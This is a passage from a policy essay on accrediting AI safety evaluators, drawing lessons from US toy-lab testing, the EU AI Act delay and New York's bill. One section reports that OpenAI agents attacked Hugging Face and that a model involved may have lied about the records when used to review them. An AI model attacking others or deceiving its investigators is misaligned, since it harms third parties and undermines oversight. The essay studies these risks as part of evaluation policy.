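| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Accreditation first appears at AAL-2, where they expect an accredited organization to lead the audit. At AAL-3, the audited company may no longer pay the auditor.

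On this scale, ordinary toy testing would rank near the bottom. The toy company sends the samples, and the laboratory trusts the company that they match the toys on sale. That level is tolerable for toys because the CPSC can buy a toy train and check it. The levels are useful because they would require an auditor to state which kinds of deception it could not have detected. The children's product certificate has no equivalent requirement.

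The scheme's weakness is that its levels mostly measure effort and access. An AAL-2 audit takes longer and gives the evaluator more access than an AAL-1 audit, but both may depend on tests that no one has validated. An accreditation body could confirm that an evaluator spent three months inside a company and interviewed the right people, and still have no way to know whether the evaluator's conclusion about cyberattacks was correct.

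### Some 700 laboratories and a few hundred evaluators

The roughly 700 laboratories on the CPSC's list serve thousands of companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organizations that specialize in evaluating the safety of advanced AI probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

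There are also very few companies to evaluate, which makes it harder for an evaluator to be financially independent. A toy laboratory that annoys one customer can find another. Financial auditors in some countries treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15 percent, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10 percent. An evaluator that works only for the leading AI developers might struggle to find seven. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

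The small number of evaluators would also make them harder to discipline. The CPSC removed four laboratories in one day without stopping the toy trade. If a regulator removed METR from a list of accredited evaluators, it would lose a large part of the country's expertise, and knowing this could discourage it from investigating METR in the first place. It could also have trouble finding another evaluator to repeat METR's work.

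But a small market has advantages. The CPSC can't look closely at 140 million shipments a year, but a government office could read every audit of every leading developer and repeat parts of some of them. Cost is also less of an obstacle than it was for small toy makers. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Illinois, would spend about 0.2 percent of it on a $1 million audit.

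The number of evaluators could also grow. The CPSC's list nearly tripled between 2010 and 2025, which fits the lesson about demand that Brundage and colleagues draw from consumer products. But a new toy laboratory can hire chemists who already know how to measure lead, while many of the people who can test an advanced AI model work for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They also want to train university researchers as part-time auditors.

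### Access, payment and publication

A toy laboratory needs only a few toys from the toy company, but an AI evaluator may need to see unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and internal records. In the United States, evaluators have generally depended on the developer's consent for this access.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given METR unusually deep access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement, in which a METR team has access like an employee's and publishes the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It argues that outsiders need to see confidential material because the company can't publish some of it without helping criminals or competitors, and it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

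The six members of the METR team use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it can't veto publication. Anthropic's statement says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Working in the company's offices on its computers is hard to reconcile with operational independence, although it may be the only safe way to let outsiders examine secret systems.

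SE Gyges's newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) answered its title question "No" a month before the team arrived. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its authority, and that the two organizations are too close. The newsletter quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

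The CPSC's independence rules cover ownership and control, so they would not catch these personal ties. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, which are hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people, and a strict rule could disqualify much of the available talent. A regulator could instead require disclosure and choose the evaluator itself, which would at least prevent the developer from selecting people it has personal ties to.

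The access arrangement is most valuable when the evaluator can compare what a company says in private with what it says in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

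No outsider could have found that discrepancy by testing the public version of Claude. But when METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's progress in November, redactions removed most of the evidence for its conclusion. A toy laboratory's report isn't public either, but the CPSC can demand it and anyone can test the toy again. With AI, readers have to trust both the evaluator and the redactions. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable, and would send disputes to arbitration.

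Paying for an evaluation raises a different problem, as METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents showed. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two, and OpenAI gave METR the roughly $400,000 in credits it used to run the model.

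That single incident used as much in credits as Brundage and colleagues had allowed in January for an entire AAL-1 audit. An evaluator with a fixed budget might have had to stop after the second day. Unlike cash, the credits buy only the use of OpenAI's models, but an evaluator that relies on a developer for them can continue only as long as the developer is willing to provide them.

The choice of model is a more serious problem than the money. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture" of the records. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. In ISO/IEC 17025 terms, METR used an instrument that it had not calibrated and that came from the company under investigation.

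Accreditation rules could deal with part of this. A laboratory may use a spectrometer from any manufacturer if it checks the readings against known samples. An evaluator could likewise plant known examples of misconduct in the records and see whether the model reports them, or have a rival company's model read a random sample of the records. Either check would add to the cost of an evaluation. A central fund, like the one that paid auditors on behalf of the factories in the Gujarat experiment, could cover this cost without charging the company under investigation. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers and a levy on the industry, but recommend more research before anyone chooses among these options.

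The European Union has tried another way to provide access. Its panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, can issue an alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The experts can therefore get information without relying on a developer's goodwill, although TNW notes that no one has settled who would pay for the computing.

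### Accreditation before the methods settle

Supporters of early accreditation can reply that most of what an accreditation body examines has little to do with test methods. It checks whether staff are competent, whether customers can put pressure on them, and whether the records are good enough for someone else to follow the work. An AI evaluator can meet those requirements now, and evaluators have begun to write some of them down. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result.

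*Outsider Oversight* begins its case with a table of audit schemes. In all six where the audited company chooses and pays an outside auditor, including toy testing, the auditor needs accreditation or something like it. This shows that governments consider accreditation necessary in such schemes, but not that it is enough. Car owners in the United States often choose where to have their exhaust tested, and research cited in the same study shows that they tend not to return to stations that fail them. Exhaust tests have a numerical limit and a standard instrument, but those features alone don't keep testers honest.

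The evidence on training is more encouraging. Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. AI evaluators also apply general requirements to messy facts, so training them together might help even without a standard test.

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation, usually run by a professional body, to state licensing. They expected demand for AI audits to grow quickly and feared that licensing would restrict supply. They thought governments lacked the staff and expertise to inspect AI themselves, and noted that regulators can still supervise an accreditation system. Studies of licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers had mostly found little or no improvement in quality. The argument about government expertise is weaker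 than it was in 2022, now that the British institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research combined.

Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential in AI, auditing and ethics, with additional ones for specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without a credential could still do limited technical work. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, which could repeat accredited auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. Auditors would then be supervised more closely than toy laboratories are, because the CPSC mostly acts on complaints.

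The objection is that the public may take "accredited" to mean that the tests work. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades, because many people think a clean audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise much less. Companies have an interest in encouraging the mistake. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue commissioned the audit and controlled its scope. The auditor reviewed documents about a single assessment without independently testing the data or models, and an accreditation body could still have found the auditor competent.

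If accreditation rewards tests that are easy to document, evaluators may choose a fixed question set over weeks of open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave, even though the open-ended work is more likely to find something new. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests important, along with access and expertise. She is right that an unrepeatable result is hard to check, but an accreditation body that required repeatability everywhere would exclude some of the most useful work.

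The objection is decisive against a general certificate for "AI safety evaluation", but much weaker against accreditation for particular tasks. The CPSC already rejects "lead testing" as too vague for a laboratory's scope, and "AI safety evaluation" is far vaguer. An honest scope for an AI evaluator in late 2026 might include checking whether a developer followed its written release procedure and running a named set of questions on a named version of a model. It would leave out any finding that a model can't help someone carry out a cyberattack. An accredited evaluator could still investigate that question and publish its findings, as long as the report said that work was outside its accreditation.

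## How could a schedule for AI evaluators avoid the same delay?

A law could avoid most of the delay by requiring evaluation from a fixed date and postponing only the accreditation requirement until the government publishes its rules. Under the CPSIA, toy companies did not have to use any outside laboratory, accredited or not, until the CPSC published its requirements for laboratories. AI developers could start with unaccredited evaluators and switch once accredited ones exist.

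That would still leave the other causes of the CPSIA's delay, which were late funding, missing test methods, unfinished rules and commissioners reluctant to impose costs. Lawmakers can plan for these too, but most of the remedies have drawbacks.

### A trigger or a calendar date

Congress had a good reason to make publication the trigger for toy testing, because a company can't hire an accredited laboratory if no laboratory can get accredited. But a trigger also lets an agency postpone the testing duty indefinitely by not publishing, without having to announce or explain the delay.

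A calendar date, like the one in Illinois, takes that power away from the agency. Companies know when to be ready, and evaluators know when they will have customers. But if the law also requires accredited evaluators and the accreditation rules are late, developers can't comply. Either the agency then has to not enforce the law, or the legislature has to change the date.

A law can combine the two by starting the duty a set time after the agency publishes its criteria, or on a fixed date if that comes first. The law then also needs to cover the case where the agency hasn't published criteria by the fixed date, and the simplest way is to write default criteria into the statute. Until the agency publishes its own, an evaluator could qualify by meeting conditions on competence and financial independence like those in Illinois, so developers would always have someone they could lawfully hire.

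Weak defaults would give developers a reason to lobby for further delay. The defaults should therefore include a rule they would want relaxed, such as a two-year ban on evaluators' staff taking jobs with developers.

### The EU's postponement

The European Union faced the same choice in 2025 and 2026. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems covering areas such as data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Some of these systems also need an assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. The Act set calendar dates for the high-risk rules, which were to apply from August 2, 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a year later to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

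The EU AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its duties for general-purpose models already applied by November 2025, when the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The Commission's main reasons were that member countries were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and that there were no harmonized standards, the technical standards companies can follow to be legally presumed compliant.

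The Commission proposed giving companies six or 12 months to comply once it had decided that standards or other support, such as its own guidelines, were available. It also proposed a final deadline in case that decision came late. Both legislatures preferred fixed dates, according to Niestadt (2026) in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes this preference to both legislatures' concern that companies wouldn't know when the rules would take effect. The EU's data protection bodies had also asked whether a movable deadline undermines legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

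The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dropped the trigger and kept only the Commission's two backstop dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | Aug. 2, 2026 | 6 months after its decision, or Dec. 2, 2027 if earlier | Dec. 2, 2027 | 16 months |
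| Built into regulated products | Aug. 2, 2027 | 12 months after its decision, or Aug. 2, 2028 if earlier | Aug. 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Fixed dates give companies less certainty than the argument suggests, because the old dates were fixed too. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. The delay benefited companies that had counted on it, while those that had prepared for August had spent the money earlier than necessary.

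The legislators also gave up the chance of an earlier start. If the standards were ready in January 2027, the Commission's trigger could have applied the rules to hiring software that July, but now the rules will not apply until December. *The EU AI Act* (2026), on the legal blog Data Protection Report, notes that the new dates give the standards committee time to publish. If the committee misses those dates too, the legislators will again have to choose whether to apply the rules before the system is ready or postpone them.

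Missing standards did more to cause the delay than missing assessors, at least for stand-alone systems. The only stand-alone systems that can need an outside assessor, called a notified body, are biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces, so a shortage of assessors can't explain the delay for other systems such as hiring software. The final law's justification for the new dates cites late standards, specifications, guidance and national authorities, but not a shortage of assessors.

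A lack of standards can worsen a shortage of assessors for regulated products. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonized standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can skip the assessor only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover the AI requirements. Until those exist, more manufacturers will need an assessor. Frontier AI evaluators could have a similar problem, because each evaluation takes longer without agreed methods and the same few evaluators can do fewer.

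The CPSC and the EU both ran into trouble because companies had to prove compliance before anyone had settled how. The CPSC suspended the tests for lead but kept the lead limits, while the EU postponed the requirements themselves. Until December 2027, a company that sells hiring software doesn't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules on human oversight, let alone prove that it does. The American approach seems better, because the lack of a test is a poor reason to suspend a rule. The EU had more reason to wait, though, because without a technical standard, "human oversight" is much less clear than a lead limit.

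The EU's approach was legally sounder. Elected legislators voted on the change and gave reasons for it, so companies did not have to rely on an agency's promise to ignore violations. But the change took just over eight months to go from proposal to law.

The EU delay will also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules generally exempt systems whose type and model was on the market before the start date. Providers can keep selling new copies as long as the design doesn't change significantly, so hiring software released in 2027 could be exempt for years. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. Under the CPSIA, toys made after the start date needed tests even if the design was old. A law on AI evaluators should follow the toy rule and cover every model a developer still runs, whenever it was released.

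### New York's dates with the rules a year late

The New York State Senate bill shows how these choices would work for AI evaluators. The state would have to publish its accreditation rules by July 1, 2028, and from January 1, 2029, developers could hire only accredited verifiers. Suppose the bill passes and the rules appear a year late, on July 1, 2029. The table compares the bill with a version that uses the CPSIA's 90-day trigger, a narrower trigger, and a stay of enforcement.

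| Design | Accredited verifiers required from, if the rules are on time | The same, if the rules are a year late | Who evaluates developers in early 2029, if the rules are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day trigger for all evaluation, as in the CPSIA | Sept. 29, 2028 | Sept. 29, 2029 | No one |
| 90-day trigger for accreditation only | Sept. 29, 2028 | Sept. 29, 2029 | Unaccredited verifiers |
| Fixed date, as in the bill | Jan. 1, 2029 | Jan. 1, 2029, though none can exist before July | No one can do so lawfully |
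| Fixed date with a stay | Jan. 1, 2029 | Jan. 1, 2029 on paper, and the end of the stay in practice | Depends on the terms of the stay |

With either trigger, delaying the rules by a year would delay accredited verification by a year. Under the CPSIA's version, developers would not have to get any evaluation before September 2029. Under the narrower trigger, they would keep hiring verifiers they choose themselves, as the bill already allows until the end of 2028, and the annual reports would continue.

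Under the fixed date, a developer that needs a verifier in March 2029 breaks the law whether it hires an unaccredited one or none. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer might sign a contract in December 2028 and argue that it had engaged its verifier before the cutoff, but that argument would probably work for only one report. If the state then needed 90 days to accredit its first verifier, developers would have had no lawful choice for about nine months.

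A stay of enforcement could solve this problem or make it worse. The office that writes the rules could not grant one alone, because the attorney general brings the penalty cases. A careful attorney general would promise not to sue developers that hired an unaccredited verifier and obtained a full report, and would end the promise 90 days after the rules appeared. This would have the same practical effect as the narrower trigger, although developers would still be breaking the law. If the promise were carelessly broad, it would suspend the whole duty. If such a stay lasted 703 days, as the CPSC's did for lead content, accredited verification would start in December 2030.

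Ninety days is also too short for AI. It suited toys because many laboratories already held the accreditation the CPSC required, but no verifier would have New York's accreditation when the rules appeared. The bill's six-month gap is more realistic.

The state could instead count the deadline from the date it has accredited, say, three verifiers with different owners, which would guarantee developers some choice. But three might never apply, just as no laboratory applied to test children's all-terrain vehicles, so this rule would need a backstop too.

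### Settled methods and early rules

The CPSIA's first four stages stayed on schedule largely because the tests already existed. A schedule for AI evaluators could likewise start with accreditation for simpler work, such as giving models fixed sets of questions or checking a developer's records to see whether it ran the tests it had promised. Accreditation for harder work, such as finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, would come later.

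Starting with the easy tests is practical, but they may miss the worst dangers. For years, laboratories had to check a toy train's paint but not its magnets. If AI accreditation started with paperwork and never went further, developers could advertise accredited audits that never examined what their models can do.

Accreditation should be introduced in stages, but evaluators should test for dangerous abilities from the start and state in their reports that this part of the work was unaccredited. Each kind of evaluation should also have its own deadline, as the CPSIA's safety rules did, so that a dispute about cyberattack tests wouldn't delay accreditation for everything else.

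Evaluators also need some rules before they begin. The CPSC's rules on repeat tests and sampling were due last. The comparable questions for AI are which of a developer's models the evaluator examines, who picks the version, and how much a model can change before it needs a new evaluation. New York's regulations on access and the minimum content of reports would be due in July 2028, probably after the first reports. Until then, verifiers would have to rely on a general right to whatever is "reasonably necessary".

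Adler's dissent is a warning against requiring too many rules in advance, since any unfinished rule can become a reason to wait. Evaluators need to know from the first day which models the law covers, what access they will get, and what pressure developers may not apply. The rule on how often to repeat evaluations can come later. Lawmakers could put the first three rules in the statute so that evaluators don't have to wait for an agency to write them. But statutes are hard to amend, and a definition of covered models may quickly become outdated.

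### Money before the first deadline

A legislature could avoid the CPSC's seven-month wait for money by funding the agency in the same act, or by collecting fees from developers well before evaluations begin, as Illinois plans to do. The money should probably arrive at least a year before the first deadline, because the agency will have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can judge an evaluator's work.

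The EU only partly followed this advice. The Commission estimated that the new tasks it proposed for its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The final law changed some of those tasks and promises the office "adequate resources", but it gives no number and leaves the decision to the normal budget process. A number in the law wouldn't guarantee the money, but it would make any shortfall obvious.

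It is safer for lawmakers to set deadlines that don't depend on funding, and to accept that an underfunded agency may need an extension. Starting the deadlines only once the money arrives would be fair to the agency, but it would let a later legislature stop the whole scheme by never funding it.

### Provisional accreditation and signed statements

The EU's amendment includes a form of provisional accreditation. Notified bodies that already assess regulated products may assess the AI in those products before getting a separate designation under the AI Act, if authorities have already checked the bodies against some of the Act's requirements for assessors. They must apply for the new designation within 18 months, by late January 2028. A body that covers several kinds of product needs to apply only once.

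But the law is unclear about when the provisional power ends. Its introductory text limits the power to 18 months, so it would expire about six months before the rules for regulated products begin. The article itself, which is the binding part, sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that has applied can probably continue while it waits. A law on AI evaluators should state this outright.

An American agency could give evaluators provisional status based on what it can already check, such as ownership, conflicts of interest, staff and record-keeping. Developers would then have someone to hire on the first day. Provisional status could become permanent, though, because an agency that depends on five evaluators will find it hard to reject one of them a year later. To limit this risk, the agency could repeat part of each provisional evaluator's first evaluation, which is feasible in such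 a small market, and require the word "provisional" on every report.

If no suitable evaluator exists, a signed statement from the developer is better than nothing. In it, an executive would say which models the company had tested, what it found, and whether it had followed its own safety framework. Adler wanted something similar from toy companies while they waited for the laboratory requirements, and the CPSC required certificates during its stay for all-terrain vehicles.

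Self-certification leaves the company to judge itself, but the attorney general can prosecute a false statement. It is also inexpensive, so after a year without incidents developers will argue that outside evaluation is unnecessary. The law should therefore allow self-certification only where a developer can't find even an unaccredited evaluator, and should make it expire automatically.

### An extension long enough to use

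The CPSIA's single 60-day extension was too short and too narrow to help much, so the commissioners relied on stays instead. An AI law could allow a six-month extension, renewable once, for late rules as well as for a shortage of evaluators. Each extension should apply to one kind of evaluation. The agency should have to publish how many evaluators had applied, why it had not accredited enough of them, and what it would do before the extension ran out. After a year, only the legislature could grant more time.

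A generous limit would probably become the normal date, with agencies using the whole year and developers planning for it. But a year with published reasons would still be much better than the lead content stay. Developers would also gain less from a delay, because they would have to use unaccredited evaluators or file signed statements in the meantime.

A law could also forbid stays of enforcement, but a ban would be hard to enforce because agencies have discretion over which cases to pursue. A second enforcer that does not answer to the agency that is behind schedule would help, such as the attorney general in New York's bill.

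The legislature can grant further extensions in time only if it hears about the problem early. The EU's legislators had more than eight months and finished six days before the deadline. An agency should therefore have to report, a year before each deadline, on whether the rules and the evaluators will be ready.

### Whether AI changes too fast for a schedule

New York's bill dates from May 2026, and its accreditation rules would be due more than two years later. By then developers will have replaced today's models several times, and many of today's tests will be useless. A critic could fairly object that a staged schedule suits lead testing, where methods changed little between 2009 and 2011, but not AI evaluation.

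The objection is strong against a schedule that fixes particular tests years in advance, but weaker against early requirements for independence, staff and records, which change slowly. The EU's data protection bodies treated the rapid evolution of AI as a reason for less delay. They invited legislators to keep the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, according to AZOP's *Joint Opinion on the European Commission's Proposal*, a summary from Croatia's data protection authority. If accreditation takes two years to set up, waiting for the methods to settle delays it further, so it makes more sense to publish basic requirements early and revise them.

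Agencies often don't revise their rules, which weakens this reply. The U.S. Code requires the CPSC to "periodically review and revise" its accreditation requirements, but the agency took more than three years to adopt a new edition of the laboratory standard. New York's office would have to review its rules every year, considering changes in the market for verifiers, gaps in their work and new science. In California, according to CalMatters, working groups will help revise the criteria, and designated evaluators will report to the state each year. The first reports can't be due until 12 months after designation, so an evaluator designated in January 2028 would report in 2029 at the earliest.

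The EU has kept its categories broad and made them easier to revise. A notified body's designation will use a list of 22 codes for kinds of AI system, which the Commission can change unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. One code covers all generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. These codes won't go out of date soon, but they are even vaguer than the "lead testing" that the CPSC rejects, because they describe the systems an assessor may examine rather than the tests it can perform.

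A better schedule would separate the slow-changing requirements from the test methods. The agency would put its rules on independence, staff and records in a regulation. It would list approved test methods in a notice that it could change within weeks and take comments on afterwards, as the CPSC could for the first three years under the Act. Each method would expire after 18 months unless the agency renewed it. If the agency forgot, evaluators would lose accreditation for that method but keep their general accreditation, so developers could still hire them. The drawbacks are that evaluators would face more frequent reassessments and developers would have more chances to lobby for easier tests.

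Ending the whole system on a fixed date would be riskier. The June draft in Congress would have ended its audit requirement after three years, according to DLA Piper. That would have forced Congress to reconsider the requirement, but opponents could have ended the audits just by blocking a vote.
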